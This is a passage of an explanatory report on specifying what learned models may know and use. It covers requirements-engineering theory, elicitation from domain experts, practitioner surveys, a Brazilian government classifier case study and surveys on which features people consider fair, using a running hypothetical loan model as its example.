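# Specifying what a learned model should know: eliciting requirements from domain experts and stakeholders

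## Requirements, specifications and models that learn from data

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers supply a set of past cases, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and general-purpose language models answer questions on many subjects. Domain experts and the people affected by a model often have views about what it may base its outputs on. For example, a radiologist may not want a diagnosis to depend on which hospital took the scan, and a loan applicant may not want a refusal to depend on their surname.

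Specifying what a learned model should know means drawing out those views (elicitation), writing them down in a form that developers can build to and testers can check, and finding out whether the trained model meets the specification. The vocabulary comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for.

A hypothetical lender wants a model to decide on personal loans, and its owner tells the developers that it should "judge people on their finances, not their background". Everyone agrees, but the requirement is still too vague to implement. "Background" might mean ethnic origin, the parents' occupations, or the street where someone grew up. "Finances" might include an inheritance, which is also part of a person's background. A developer cannot tell from this sentence whether to delete a column or collect different training data, and a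 tester cannot tell what result would count as a failure.

### The world, the machine and the argument that joins them

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the standard way of analyzing such a sentence in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". According to Zave, its main lesson is that requirements are only about the environment. The owner's wish is about who gets a loan and why, and it would be the same if clerks made the decisions.

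The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course, condenses Zave and Jackson's definitions using two grammatical moods. A domain assumption is indicative, meaning it describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. A requirement is optative, meaning it describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. A specification is also optative, but developers can implement it directly. Zave and Jackson had the customer's desires in mind, which is too narrow for models that make decisions about people. In this report, a requirement is therefore any condition that people want to be true in the world once the system is in use, whether or not anyone has written it down. Some requirements surface only when people see a trial model's outputs. A specification is a statement of what the system itself must do, precise enough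 to check.

One line connects the three:

D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the requirement R must hold in every situation where the domain assumptions D hold and the system meets the specification S. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the original version, which uses K for domain knowledge and requires a proof, K, S ⊢ R. It also requires a proof that K and S do not contradict each other, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, and the lender could then prove any requirement. Two further conditions are informal. Somebody has to check with the customer that R covers everything the customer wants, and somebody has to check that K is true.

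For the loan model, a first attempt might look like this:

- R: whether an applicant gets a loan depends on ability to repay, and not on ethnic origin or family background.
- S: the model reads income, existing debts and payment history and nothing else, and approves when its estimated probability of default is below 5%.
- D: the recorded figures are accurate, the estimates built on them track ability to repay, and none of the three inputs carries information about origin or family beyond its bearing on repayment.

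If all of D is true, meeting S is enough to achieve R. The last assumption is the least certain. Someone who arrived in the country two years ago has a short payment history however reliable they are, so payment history can act as a proxy for barred information. A proxy is a permitted input that stands in for barred information because the two are statistically associated. The developers can therefore meet S in full without the owner getting R.

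In conventional engineering, a specification can also be derived correctly from a false assumption. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot observe what the driver wants, so the designers have it monitor engine speed, assuming that this rises only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning also raises it. Van Lamsweerde cites an Airbus A320 landing in the rain at Warsaw as a real case. The braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres aquaplane.

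### What changes when the behaviour is learned

Somebody at least wrote S for a handwritten program, but nobody writes the decision rule of a learned model. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists about how they handle requirements. Their paper, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, borrows an analogy with compilation, in which training turns source into a program and the source is both the code and the training data. If the lender trains its model to imitate ten years of its loan officers' decisions, those decisions become part of the specification, along with any habits of the officers that no one would have agreed to write down.

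The data also carries assumptions. If the lender trains on repayment instead, it has records only for people it approved, so the model's estimates for everyone else depend on the assumption that refused applicants would have repaid as accepted applicants with similar figures did. That assumption belongs in D, but it will not appear in any document unless somebody thinks to ask about it.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, build a method on this difficulty. They treat each failure of a learned system as a counterexample to D, S ⊨ R, meaning an admissible situation in which the system does what its developers built it to do and the requirement still fails. They demonstrate the method on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. An automated search over scenarios found failures with children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.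 The developers can then repair any of the three terms. They can change S, say by adding training data or moving a threshold, restate R, or make D explicit and narrower, for instance by declaring extreme fog outside the car's operating conditions.

All three repairs restore the logic, but they are not equally good for the people affected. If the loan model fails recent arrivals, the lender could gather foreign credit records (a change to S) or announce that the model covers only applicants with five years of local history (a change to D). The second repair makes the argument valid but still leaves recent arrivals without a loan. Bennaceur and colleagues also acknowledge that their search covers only the kinds of variation someone has described, so it cannot show that no other failures exist.

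The other change is that "the system meets S" is no longer simply true or false. A model that estimates risk will sometimes be wrong, so its specification has to set acceptable error rates. Van Lamsweerde remarks that satisfaction arguments get much more complicated once requirements take the form "in at least X% of the cases", and that engineers have little support for handling them. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) writes such a specification as an evaluation dataset, a list of measured quantities m₁, m₂, …, and a limit τ for each. The system is acceptable if mⱼ ≤ τⱼ for every j (with the inequality reversed for quantities that should be high). A finite test can only estimate whether this holds, so Alenezi calls a test procedure sound at level δ if the probability that it passes an unacceptable system is at most δ. A system that passes may still become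 unacceptable later, even if the model hasn't changed, because the population of applicants can shift until the evaluation data no longer resembles it.

### Four meanings of "what the model should know"

The owner's sentence also runs together several limits that call for different tools.

The most familiar limit is on which inputs, or features, the model may use. For example, the model might use income but not place of birth. A developer can enforce this by leaving a column out, and an auditor can confirm it by reading the list of columns.

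Requirements can also constrain how the model uses its permitted inputs. If two applicants differ only in debt, the model should never rate the one with more debt as the safer borrower. A model that uses only approved features can still break this rule if a quirk of the training data links more debt with lower risk.

When a single input contains many kinds of information, which evidence a model may use is a separate question from which inputs it may receive. For example, a model may be allowed to read whole bank statements and base its decision on balances and missed payments, but not on a monthly donation to a mosque. Similarly, a physician may let a model read a medical scan but want it to rely on the tissue and ignore a label in the corner. Sometimes people recognise the evidence immediately but cannot define it, as with pedestrians.

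If the lender uses a general-purpose language model to draft decision letters, the model already has facts and skills that no one at the lender chose, including knowledge of which surnames are common in which communities. The lender wants the model to know lending law and has no use for its ability to guess ethnicity, but the lender cannot remove that ability by deleting a column of data.

Permitted knowledge covers the inputs, relationships, evidence, facts and skills that a deployed model is allowed to use. If someone asks domain experts "what should the model know?" without saying which of these they mean, the experts will answer different questions.

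### Possessing information and using it

A model, or the organisation running it, possesses a piece of information if someone could recover it from what they hold. The model uses the information if changing it would change the output. Either can happen without the other. A language model can possess the association between surnames and origins without that association affecting any letter it writes, and the loan model can sort people by origin through a proxy even though it has no field for origin.

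Collecting data and using it in a model are subject to different rules. European data protection law ties personal data to purposes that people have consented to in advance. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees, a data scientist with more than twenty years' experience, described the problem this creates. The interviewee expects to need about 20 of 100 features but cannot know which 20 before training, and so asks for consent to all of them. The legal department then objects that the team is collecting 80 features it does not use, "and that is illegal". The offence in this case is holding data without using it, whereas rules against discrimination in lending mostly restrict how data is used.

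A ban on using certain information also differs from a duty to know it. Vogelsang and Borg point out that race and gender are illegal features in systems for insurance policies or for filtering job candidates, while one interviewee thought both might be essential in medical decision support. In the owner's sentence, "judge people on their finances" is a duty and "not their background" is a ban. Bans are easier to write, but they are also easier to satisfy with a bad model, since one that refuses every applicant complies with any ban on inputs. To test the duty, somebody has to change an applicant's finances, for instance by raising their debts from 2,000 to 40,000, and confirm that the estimated risk goes up.

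To check whether approval rates differ by ethnic origin, a tester needs to know the applicants' origins, so the lender may have to keep this information for audits even though the model must not use it.

### What makes a specification checkable

Under Zave and Jackson's conditions, a specification may not constrain the environment, mention things in which the machine has no part, or refer to the future. "Approve the applicants who will repay" breaks the last condition, while "Approve when the default probability estimated from the file is below 5%" is acceptable. The terms also need what Jackson calls designations, which are informal but exact statements of what each word refers to in the world. For "background", the lender has to settle on a list of what counts, and the people with a say over that list decide much of the policy.

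*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of a contract to learned models. A contract here is an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a stress test could show to be false. The paper describes three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares performance across groups, such as error rates for applicants under and over thirty. A shifted test measures performance on data that differs from the training data in a chosen way, such as applications from a region where the lender has never operated. A contrastive test changes one thing in a single case and measures the effect on the output.

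A contrastive contract for the loan model might require that replacing the applicant's place of birth throughout the file, and changing nothing else, alters the decision in no more than 1% of cases. If the true rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no altered decisions in 299 randomly drawn files would be below 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 files with no altered decisions would satisfy Alenezi's condition with δ = 0.05. This would give the lender good evidence about place of birth, but the owner asked about background, and the test doesn't change schools, surnames or streets.

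### Equal accuracy, different knowledge

Ordinary accuracy testing can't be relied on to settle these questions, because a model that relies on the wrong things often does no worse on the test. Suppose that in the lender's records income x₁ and a neighbourhood wealth score x₂, put on the same scale, are equal for every past applicant. A model that scores people as a·x₁ + b·x₂ gives each of them (a + b)·x₁, so the data can determine only the sum a + b. The model could use income alone (a = 1, b = 0) or the neighbourhood score alone (a = 0, b = 1). These two versions get identical results on any test set from the same records, but they give different scores to a well-paid applicant from a poor neighbourhood.

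D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values. Their clearest example here is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, with data on 703,782 patients. They trained 15 versions, using three variants of the network and five seeds for each. On the standard test, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they identify patients who go on to develop the injury. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and the versions' scores spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in seed changed their decisions to very different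 extents, and mostly for different patients.

An engineer can measure this reliance on the time of day, but it takes a kidney specialist to judge how much is appropriate. The timing of a blood test reflects ward routine and staffing, which vary between hospitals, but D'Amour and colleagues note that kidney function also varies over the day.

The same team found a similar spread in BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 versions to rate how alike two sentences are, and the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between a version's associations of gender with profession and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and was only weakly related to accuracy.

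Statisticians call the set of nearly equivalent models the Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose error is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's, and notes that the right ε depends on the application. Someone therefore has to decide how large a difference in error can be ignored. The set can be large. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports that the Rashomon ratio, roughly the share of candidate models in the set, ranged from 0.45 to 1 on nine public credit-risk datasets.

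If many models are equally accurate, the lender can search them for one that also meets the owner's requirement. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a proposed reading of American discrimination law that would require companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives in this way. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work showing that a model drawn at random from a set of equally accurate ones may discriminate far more than the best one available. The same paper warns that listing the whole set is generally intractable, so a search may miss the best candidate.

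How much accuracy a model loses under a requirement depends on why it was relying on the wrong feature. In the kidney case, D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamp and got identical accuracy, though they call that result preliminary. The model had not needed the timestamp to fit the data. They contrast this with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement, so they predicted the diagnosis, and the most accurate model on that data had to use them. Forbidding the use of ink would lower the test score but make the model more useful in a clinic where no one has marked the lesions yet. The lender cannot tell from an accuracy figure which of these situations it is in, so it has to write the requirement down, retrain the model under it, and compare the results.

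## How requirements are drawn out of people, documents and trial models

Before the lender can write its requirement down, somebody has to get it from people who may never have put it into words. Programmers met this problem in the 1970s when they were building expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that a human specialist supplies. They had no training data, so the program lacked any rule the specialist couldn't state.

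### Getting rules out of experts

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one of the quicker projects, PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Engineers worked through 100 chosen cases with a lung physiologist and derived 55 if-then rules that no medical textbook contained. One rule concludes with a certainty of 0.9 that a patient has emphysema if the patient has at least mild airway obstruction, gas passes poorly from the lungs into the blood, the lungs hold at least 110% of the predicted volume, and the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with an expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two severity ratings had to match.

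Much of this knowledge was tacit, which means the physiologist used it but could not state it on request. Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and he thought a second person could uncover such knowledge by taking the expert through many specific problems. The engineers added each rule to PUFF as it emerged and ran more cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised or frustrated by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far.

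PUFF took just under 50 hours of the physiologist's time and just under 20 person-weeks of engineering, even with reasoning software borrowed from an earlier medical program. A hospital that wanted a similar system for another department had to start again with another specialist. This became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because a computer could apply thousands of rules, but engineers could add them only as fast as they could get them from an expert. According to the review *First generation expert systems* (1988), builders also tended to put too much trust in textbooks and in how experts said they solved problems.

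In 1988, Compton and Jansen proposed a method called ripple-down rules to get round the bottleneck, drawing on years of maintenance work on a program that interpreted thyroid tests. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* reports that the experts who corrected the program justified their judgements but never explained how they had reached them, and that their justifications varied with the context. Ripple-down rules require experts only to justify a judgement in a particular context.

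Suppose a loan system contains the rule "if debts exceed half of annual income, refuse", and a loan officer disagrees when it refuses a newly qualified doctor. The system shows the officer the case that originally prompted the rule, say a shop worker with similar debts, and the officer picks out a feature that distinguishes the doctor, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The system then attaches an exception to the rule ("except if the applicant has such a contract, approve") and stores the doctor's case with it. The exception's condition must be true of the doctor and false of the shop worker, so the shop worker's correct refusal stands. If the exception later proves too generous, another officer can attach a further exception to it, so nobody has to state the whole lending policy.

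Pathologists adopted the method readily. In an early system, one staff pathologist added more than 950 rules in nine months alongside routine work, without needing programming skills. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2005) reported on a laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while interpreting six million cases, or about one new rule for every 375 cases. They regard the continuing additions as the clearest evidence that the system is valuable to the laboratory. The additions are reasonable evidence that pathologists found the rules worth writing, but they don't show how often the resulting comments were right.

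Developers of learned models avoid the bottleneck by collecting experts' decisions without their reasons. This makes the models much cheaper to build, but it also means that when an expert corrects a model, the reason for the correction is lost. Suppose the loan officer overturns the model's refusal of the doctor's loan, and the developers add the case to the training data marked "approve". The data then contains the new answer but not the signed contract that justified it, and the model may fit the case by treating everyone from the doctor's postcode as a safer borrower.

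### What developers need to ask

Developers therefore still have to ask people about their reasons and about the data. Vogelsang and Borg conclude from their interviews that a team should involve data scientists, legal experts and people who know the business from the start, and should decide early which characteristics the model must not use to tell people apart. Software can help balance a model's treatment of different groups, but as one interviewee put it, "you have to know upfront which attributes you want to or must balance".

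The team also has to find out which decisions will need an explanation, and for whom. An interviewee who worked in finance said that customers usually preferred a model they could understand, even when it predicted less well. Experts' hunches are also worth collecting. If a loan officer believes that seasonal workers repay late but reliably, the team can look for data on employment contracts, which it might not otherwise have thought to request.

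Some of the most useful answers are about how the data was produced. One interviewee had seen a model perform well in development but prove useless in practice. The client had also been using the data to monitor the people who entered it, so they had been entering whatever the incentive system rewarded. In the previous section's terms, the developers had made a false domain assumption. More testing on the same records would not have exposed it, but the people entering the data could presumably have explained the problem quickly.

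Vogelsang and Borg also worry about the small decisions data scientists make while preparing data, such as what to exclude as an outlier. Data scientists may choose whatever improves the model's score. A data scientist at the lender might drop every applicant with a recorded income of zero, assuming the zeros are typing errors, when a loan officer would know that many of these applicants are students or carers.

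Once a model exists, data scientists can question domain experts again. They can rank the model's features by their influence on the output and ask an expert to review the list. One interviewee gave the example of checking whether religion determines who gets a job. This works only if the model is transparent enough for its features to be ranked and the expert can recognize a proxy for a feature such as religion.

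### Who sets the threshold

Someone also has to decide how well the model must perform, and customers are often poorly equipped to do so. The most experienced interviewee said, "The customers don't understand the performance measures." Another gave the standard example of a dataset in which 10% of the entries are errors, where a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate.

The experienced interviewee had done better with a measure called lift, which compares a model with random selection. If 15% of a population belong to the group a company is looking for, and 60% of the people a model selects belong to it, the lift is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. The model finds the right people four times as often as random selection would, which is easier to grasp than "60% precision".

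Vogelsang and Borg would have a requirements engineer do this kind of translation, and in particular ask whether the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The loan model shows why that question is more useful than asking for a number. Say a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it ℓ. Approving someone with default probability p then brings in (1 − p)g − pℓ on average, which is positive when

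p < g / (g + ℓ).

The 5% limit in the lender's specification is right only if a default costs 19 times what a repaid loan earns. The owner may not know whether 5% is sensible, but probably knows roughly what a default costs. This calculation leaves out how a refusal affects the applicant, and nobody will add that unless someone thinks to ask about it.

These findings come from interviews of about an hour each with four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. None was a customer or a domain expert, so the claim that customers don't understand the measures is only the data scientists' view.

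### What practitioners report

Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed a much larger group for *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. From January to April 2022, they collected 188 complete responses from practitioners in 25 countries. Most questions allowed more than one answer.

Asked who deals with requirements, 56% of respondents named project leaders, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers. Only two of the 188 respondents described themselves as requirements engineers, so the specialists whom Vogelsang and Borg wanted to do the translating are mostly absent.

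Interviews were the most common way to find out what people wanted (56%), followed by prototypes, scenarios and workshops (43% or 44% each). To record the results, 37% used notebooks (working files that mix code, output and comments) and 36% used user stories (short descriptions of something a user wants to do). About 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all. Notebooks are handy for the person writing the code, but a loan officer is unlikely to open one, let alone object to something in it.

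In a survey by Alves and colleagues, 67% of respondents counted managing customer expectations among the most difficult activities, and 57% chose aligning requirements with the data. Elicitation and analysis ranked much lower, at 29%. Yet when respondents described their problems in their own words, they most often complained about not understanding the problem or the business, and about unclear goals and requirements. They also complained that customers and domain experts were unavailable or not engaged. These problems are largely failures of elicitation.

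The rankings are uncertain. Alves and colleagues report confidence intervals about half a percentage point wide, which is far too narrow for a survey of 170 people. Ordinary sampling error on a figure near 55% is 7 or 8 points in either direction. The sample also wasn't random, since the researchers sent the link to partner companies and posted it on social media. So we can't conclude from the survey whether project leaders or data scientists do more of this work.

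Notebooks are also less widely popular than the overall figures suggest. Alves, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, analysed the 72 Brazilian responses separately and found notebooks at 47% and user stories at 31%. Subtracting those responses from the total puts user stories ahead in the other countries, at roughly 40% compared with 31% for notebooks. The gap between requirements engineers and everyone else is too large for the Brazilian responses to explain, and the figure for undocumented requirements is about 17% in both analyses.

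### A Brazilian project in detail

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) traces what happened to one project's unwritten requirements from January 2025 to March 2026, which a survey can't do. Brazil's national participation platform lets citizens submit proposals on public policy, and it had accumulated more than 60,000 of them. The team that maintains the platform was building a model to sort the proposals by theme so that government managers could report on them and reply. "Classify the proposals by theme" is about as vague as the loan owner's sentence. It doesn't specify what counts as a theme, whose vocabulary to use, or how many mistakes a manager should tolerate.

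The researchers gathered all 43 project documents they could find: entries from the task tracker, code changes, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes. They looked for any condition the system had to meet for people to accept, integrate or use it, whether or not anyone had called it a requirement. After merging different wordings of the same need, they had 95 requirements and criteria. They then interviewed six people, five from the team and one who had directed the government body that requested the platform, and asked them to confirm or correct the reconstructed history.

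Ferreira and colleagues call an item "formalised" if a task entry or meeting note states it explicitly. This is much less demanding than requiring a test that a machine could run, but only 38 of the 95 items met the standard.

| Kind of item | Found | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements (what the system does) | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirements (qualities such as speed or security) | 12 | 6 |
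| Acceptance criteria (when to accept an output) | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria (how to assess the system) | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria (what would make the project worthwhile) | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

The bottom rows show that people recorded what the system should do more often than how to judge it, and that nobody recorded what would make it worth having.

Part of the reason is that no one had asked for the model. The government's work plan did not mention AI. The team offered the model, and the requesting body, in its director's words, "just gave the OK". Technical staff were the first to record every functional and non-functional requirement in the documents. However, the researchers had no documents from the government side, so this may understate the officials' contribution.

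The team began with topic modelling, which groups texts by their content without preset categories. Someone still had to decide what the categories should be, but nobody had clear authority to do so. A draft dictionary of categories went to several parties, including the requesting body, and seemed nearly finished when it came back with the comment "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view".

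The team resolved the impasse with a government taxonomy that federal agencies already used, the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government. The director said the requesting body had suggested it because they considered it the best one available, though not a good one. Another interviewee also claimed to have suggested it, because it applied to any agency and any topic. Others liked it because managers knew the terms, or because it gave the team an official source to cite if anyone asked where the themes came from. With fixed categories, the team could move to supervised learning, in which people label examples and the model learns to reproduce the labels.

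The most important part of the specification came from a document written for another purpose. It got the project moving, but the director called it "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen", and citizens had written the proposals. It also didn't specify how many themes a proposal could have. The director thought that almost every proposal touched several policies, and an engineer said that some belonged to three or four categories, but the team capped the output at two for simplicity.

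Other requirements appeared when people looked at results. The themes from topic modelling took so much effort to read that they would have overloaded managers, which strengthened the case for stable, familiar categories. Domain experts who examined a sample of classifications found them "still very far off", but did not say how close they needed to be. When the team put the model into service, it discovered that the government's production servers had no graphics processors, which it had used to develop the model.

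The team never agreed on a threshold for acceptable performance. One of its political scientists expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined it. Experts read examples and judged whether each proposal belonged to its theme. Another test, a political one, was whether the system was mature enough to go live without damaging the platform's credibility. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the classifier had reached production, or that anyone had checked whether managers found it useful.

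The researchers found no sign that the citizens who submitted proposals had helped to choose the categories or check the results. They also found no real discussion of whether the model worked less well for some groups or some ways of writing. But they did not interview any citizens or ask the team about bias, so such discussions may have taken place without being recorded.

It is also an insider's study of a single case. The first author was an engineer on the team, conducted all six interviews and did most of the analysis, including of some decisions he had taken part in. A second researcher reviewed the coding of the interviews. The count of 95 depends on how the researchers split and merged items, and someone else might have arrived at 70 or 120, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 40%. The lack of a written success criterion doesn't depend on how the items were split.

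### Before the data or after the first outputs

In their manifesto *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue that teams should define requirements before collecting any data. In their view, a model that does something unintended is breaking a requirement that people may well have known about from the start.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers were training models to detect the disease in chest scans. One commonly used set of comparison scans came from children, and models trained on it learned to tell adults from children. A requirement that both groups cover the same ages is simple to write, but it is much easier to meet before anyone has collected the scans.

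Giunchiglia and colleagues' main medical example is the risk of developing diabetes. Anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within ten, so the risk over a shorter period can never exceed the risk over a longer one. They used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to train separate models to predict the risk within one year, two years and so on up to ten. With logistic regression and random forests, about 20% of patients received at least one prediction that was lower than the prediction for a shorter period. With neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the figure was over 99%. Random forests had the fewest violations but also the worst predictive performance at five years, so choosing the best performer would not have solved the problem. Giunchiglia and colleagues concede that this fault probably does little direct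 harm.

They don't expect the first list of requirements to be final. If a team finds something unexpected at any stage of their process, it goes back and checks first whether the requirements were suitable, then whether the data were.

Ferreira and colleagues concluded from the Brazilian project that most requirements emerged after modelling had started, but their counts are less clear-cut. Of the 93 items they could place in the project's history, 36 first appeared in the opening phase and 29 while the team was preparing the model for service. The opening phase already included the first topic models, so the counts don't separate what people knew beforehand from what they learned by looking at outputs.

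Some of the requirements that emerged late had existed for some time, but nobody had written them down. When the interviewer showed the director a table of results, the director immediately asked why each proposal had only one tag, and said that the team had discussed multiple tags before. The project also had no one with the authority and the interest to settle such questions, so we can't conclude from it that a serious attempt to ask people in January 2025 would have failed. The manifesto has the opposite weakness, because it relies on examples in which the requirement was easy to state in advance. It also doesn't compare projects that began with requirements to projects that didn't.

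I think much of the disagreement arises because each side has different requirements in mind. The diabetes rule follows from the meaning of probability, so people can write it down without seeing a model. Whether "domestic violence" and "gender violence" should be separate themes depends on what managers will do with them, and a manager may have no opinion until a proposal is misfiled. The lender's owner can say on the first day that the model must not use ethnic origin and that more debt must never lower the estimated risk. The owner is much less likely to foresee that the model will treat a two-year gap in payment history as a warning sign, and may object only after meeting a refused applicant who spent those years caring for a parent.

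Some requirements also have a deadline. The lender has to start collecting the ethnic-origin data for its audits early, because it can't easily go back to applicants from three years ago. Requirements on whom the data should cover have a deadline too.

Waiting for outputs also has a drawback, because the outputs influence what people ask for. In the Brazilian project's separate climate policy strand, a ministry agreed with the themes produced by a prototype built on commercial AI services. According to one interviewee, that output then became the standard for the team's own models, which had to "at least handle this". It may have been a good standard, but agreeing with themes it was shown is different from the ministry saying what it needed. People who grade language model outputs also revise their criteria as they go, an effect known as criteria drift.

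Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried a compromise approach with EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company that wanted to warn people about scam messages. In the first two weeks, the team worked through a list of 60 common concerns, wrote a specification that it expected to revise, and checked whether the available data could support it. It then improved the models in stages, each with its own metrics and acceptance criteria. EXA's representatives helped define the first version fit to release, which gave them a say in the threshold. The first scam-message classifier released beat the company's existing solution. But there was no comparison project, and the first author had helped run this one, so it's hard to know how much the method contributed.

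The team's main complaint was that the specification was hard to keep in use. It was long and needed an experienced person to lead the discussions. Without one, it risked becoming a "dead document" that helped newcomers but that the team reopened less often than it had meant to. Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a "requirement revealed" field to every experiment report, so that whoever notices a new requirement records it on the spot. This would work well alongside an early specification, which needs some routine for keeping it up to date.

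Twelve people assessed the method at EXA: ten members of the development team, the project lead and the company's business owner. The business owner was the closest they had to a user on questions such as what the model may read in someone's private messages.

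## Asking affected people which information a model may use

Other researchers have questioned people outside the project. They usually ask whether it is fair to use a particular feature for a particular decision, which is narrower than asking what the model should know. The answer can depend on both the feature and the decision. Most people would presumably accept an eyesight test for a driving licence but object to one for a loan. The answers concern procedural fairness (how someone makes a decision), not outcome fairness (who ends up with what).

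### What makes a feature seem fair

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 576 Americans about the information used by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates from a long questionnaire how likely a defendant is to offend again. The researchers told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a program that considered a certain kind of information to help decide whom to release on bail. Respondents then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that using this information was fair.

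Of the 576 respondents, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A survey company recruited the other 380 to resemble the American population. The table shows the first group's answers, leaving out neutral ones. The second group ranked the features similarly but disagreed more among themselves.

| Feature | Example of what COMPAS asks | Fair | Unfair |
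|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Type of offence | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | Number of parole violations | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Hard drugs as a juvenile | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | Trouble paying bills | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Skill at "sweet talking" people | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | Whether the hungry may steal | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Crime in the area | 30% | 64% |
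| Family's and friends' criminal history | Friends' arrests | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Feeling left out | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | High-school grades | 21% | 71% |

More than half of this group thought it unfair to use five of the ten features, although none of them records race or sex and anti-discrimination law does not restrict them. A lender that removed only the legally protected characteristics would miss most of what these respondents objected to.

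To find out why, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked respondents to rate features on eight properties. The first four were whether a feature can be assessed reliably, is relevant to the decision, is private, and is something a person can change by choice (volitionality). The other four were whether the feature can cause the person to breach bail, whether using it could create a vicious cycle, whether using it could harm legally protected groups, and whether membership of such a group can cause it.

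Relevance mattered most by far. With the other ratings held fixed, each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47. For someone with a 40% chance of judging a feature fair, seeing it as two points more relevant would raise that chance to about 80%. Each extra point on reliability, volitionality or causing the outcome multiplied the odds by 1.18 to 1.29. Seeing a risk of a vicious cycle lowered the odds (0.84), and privacy had a barely detectable effect (0.95).

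The two properties concerning protected groups had no detectable effect after controlling for the others. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to discrimination, since the list included neither race nor sex. In a related survey that included both, the same research group found them among the least acceptable features.

The respondents disagreed more about the features themselves than about how to reason from them. In the Mechanical Turk group, a single statistical model used a person's eight ratings of a feature to predict whether that person would call it unfair. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing "not unfair". But people gave very different ratings for the causal properties, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes someone breach bail. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that if people share a way of reasoning and differ over facts,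 better evidence could bring their verdicts together.

That may be too optimistic, because "relevant" is ambiguous. It can mean that school grades help to predict who breaches bail, or that a judge ought to consider them. Respondents may call them irrelevant because they object to the use of grades, and a chart showing that grades predict well would then not change their answer. The researchers checked that asking about fairness in the same survey had hardly altered the property ratings. This rules out an effect of the questionnaire's wording, but respondents may have made moral judgments without being prompted.

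### From approval to a list of features

A developer needs a decision about the whole set of inputs, but approval rates for single features don't determine how many people approve of the set. Suppose the lender asks ten applicants about three features. Nine approve of using existing debts, eight approve of payment history and seven approve of job type, which makes six objections in total. Only four applicants approve of using all three features if the objections came from six different people, but seven do if they all came from the same three people.

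With totals of 9, 8 and 7, the number of people who accept all three features could therefore be anything from 4 to 7. Multiplying the shares gives about 5 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), but this assumes that disliking one feature is unrelated to disliking another. The range widens quickly with more features. If ten features each have 90% approval, the share of people who accept all ten could be anything from zero to 90%. The lender has to keep each person's answers together, because approval totals for each feature don't show how many people accept the full set.

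Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a companion paper from 2018, build their method on this count. For a set of features F, they define

approval(F) = (people who approve of every feature in F) / (people asked)

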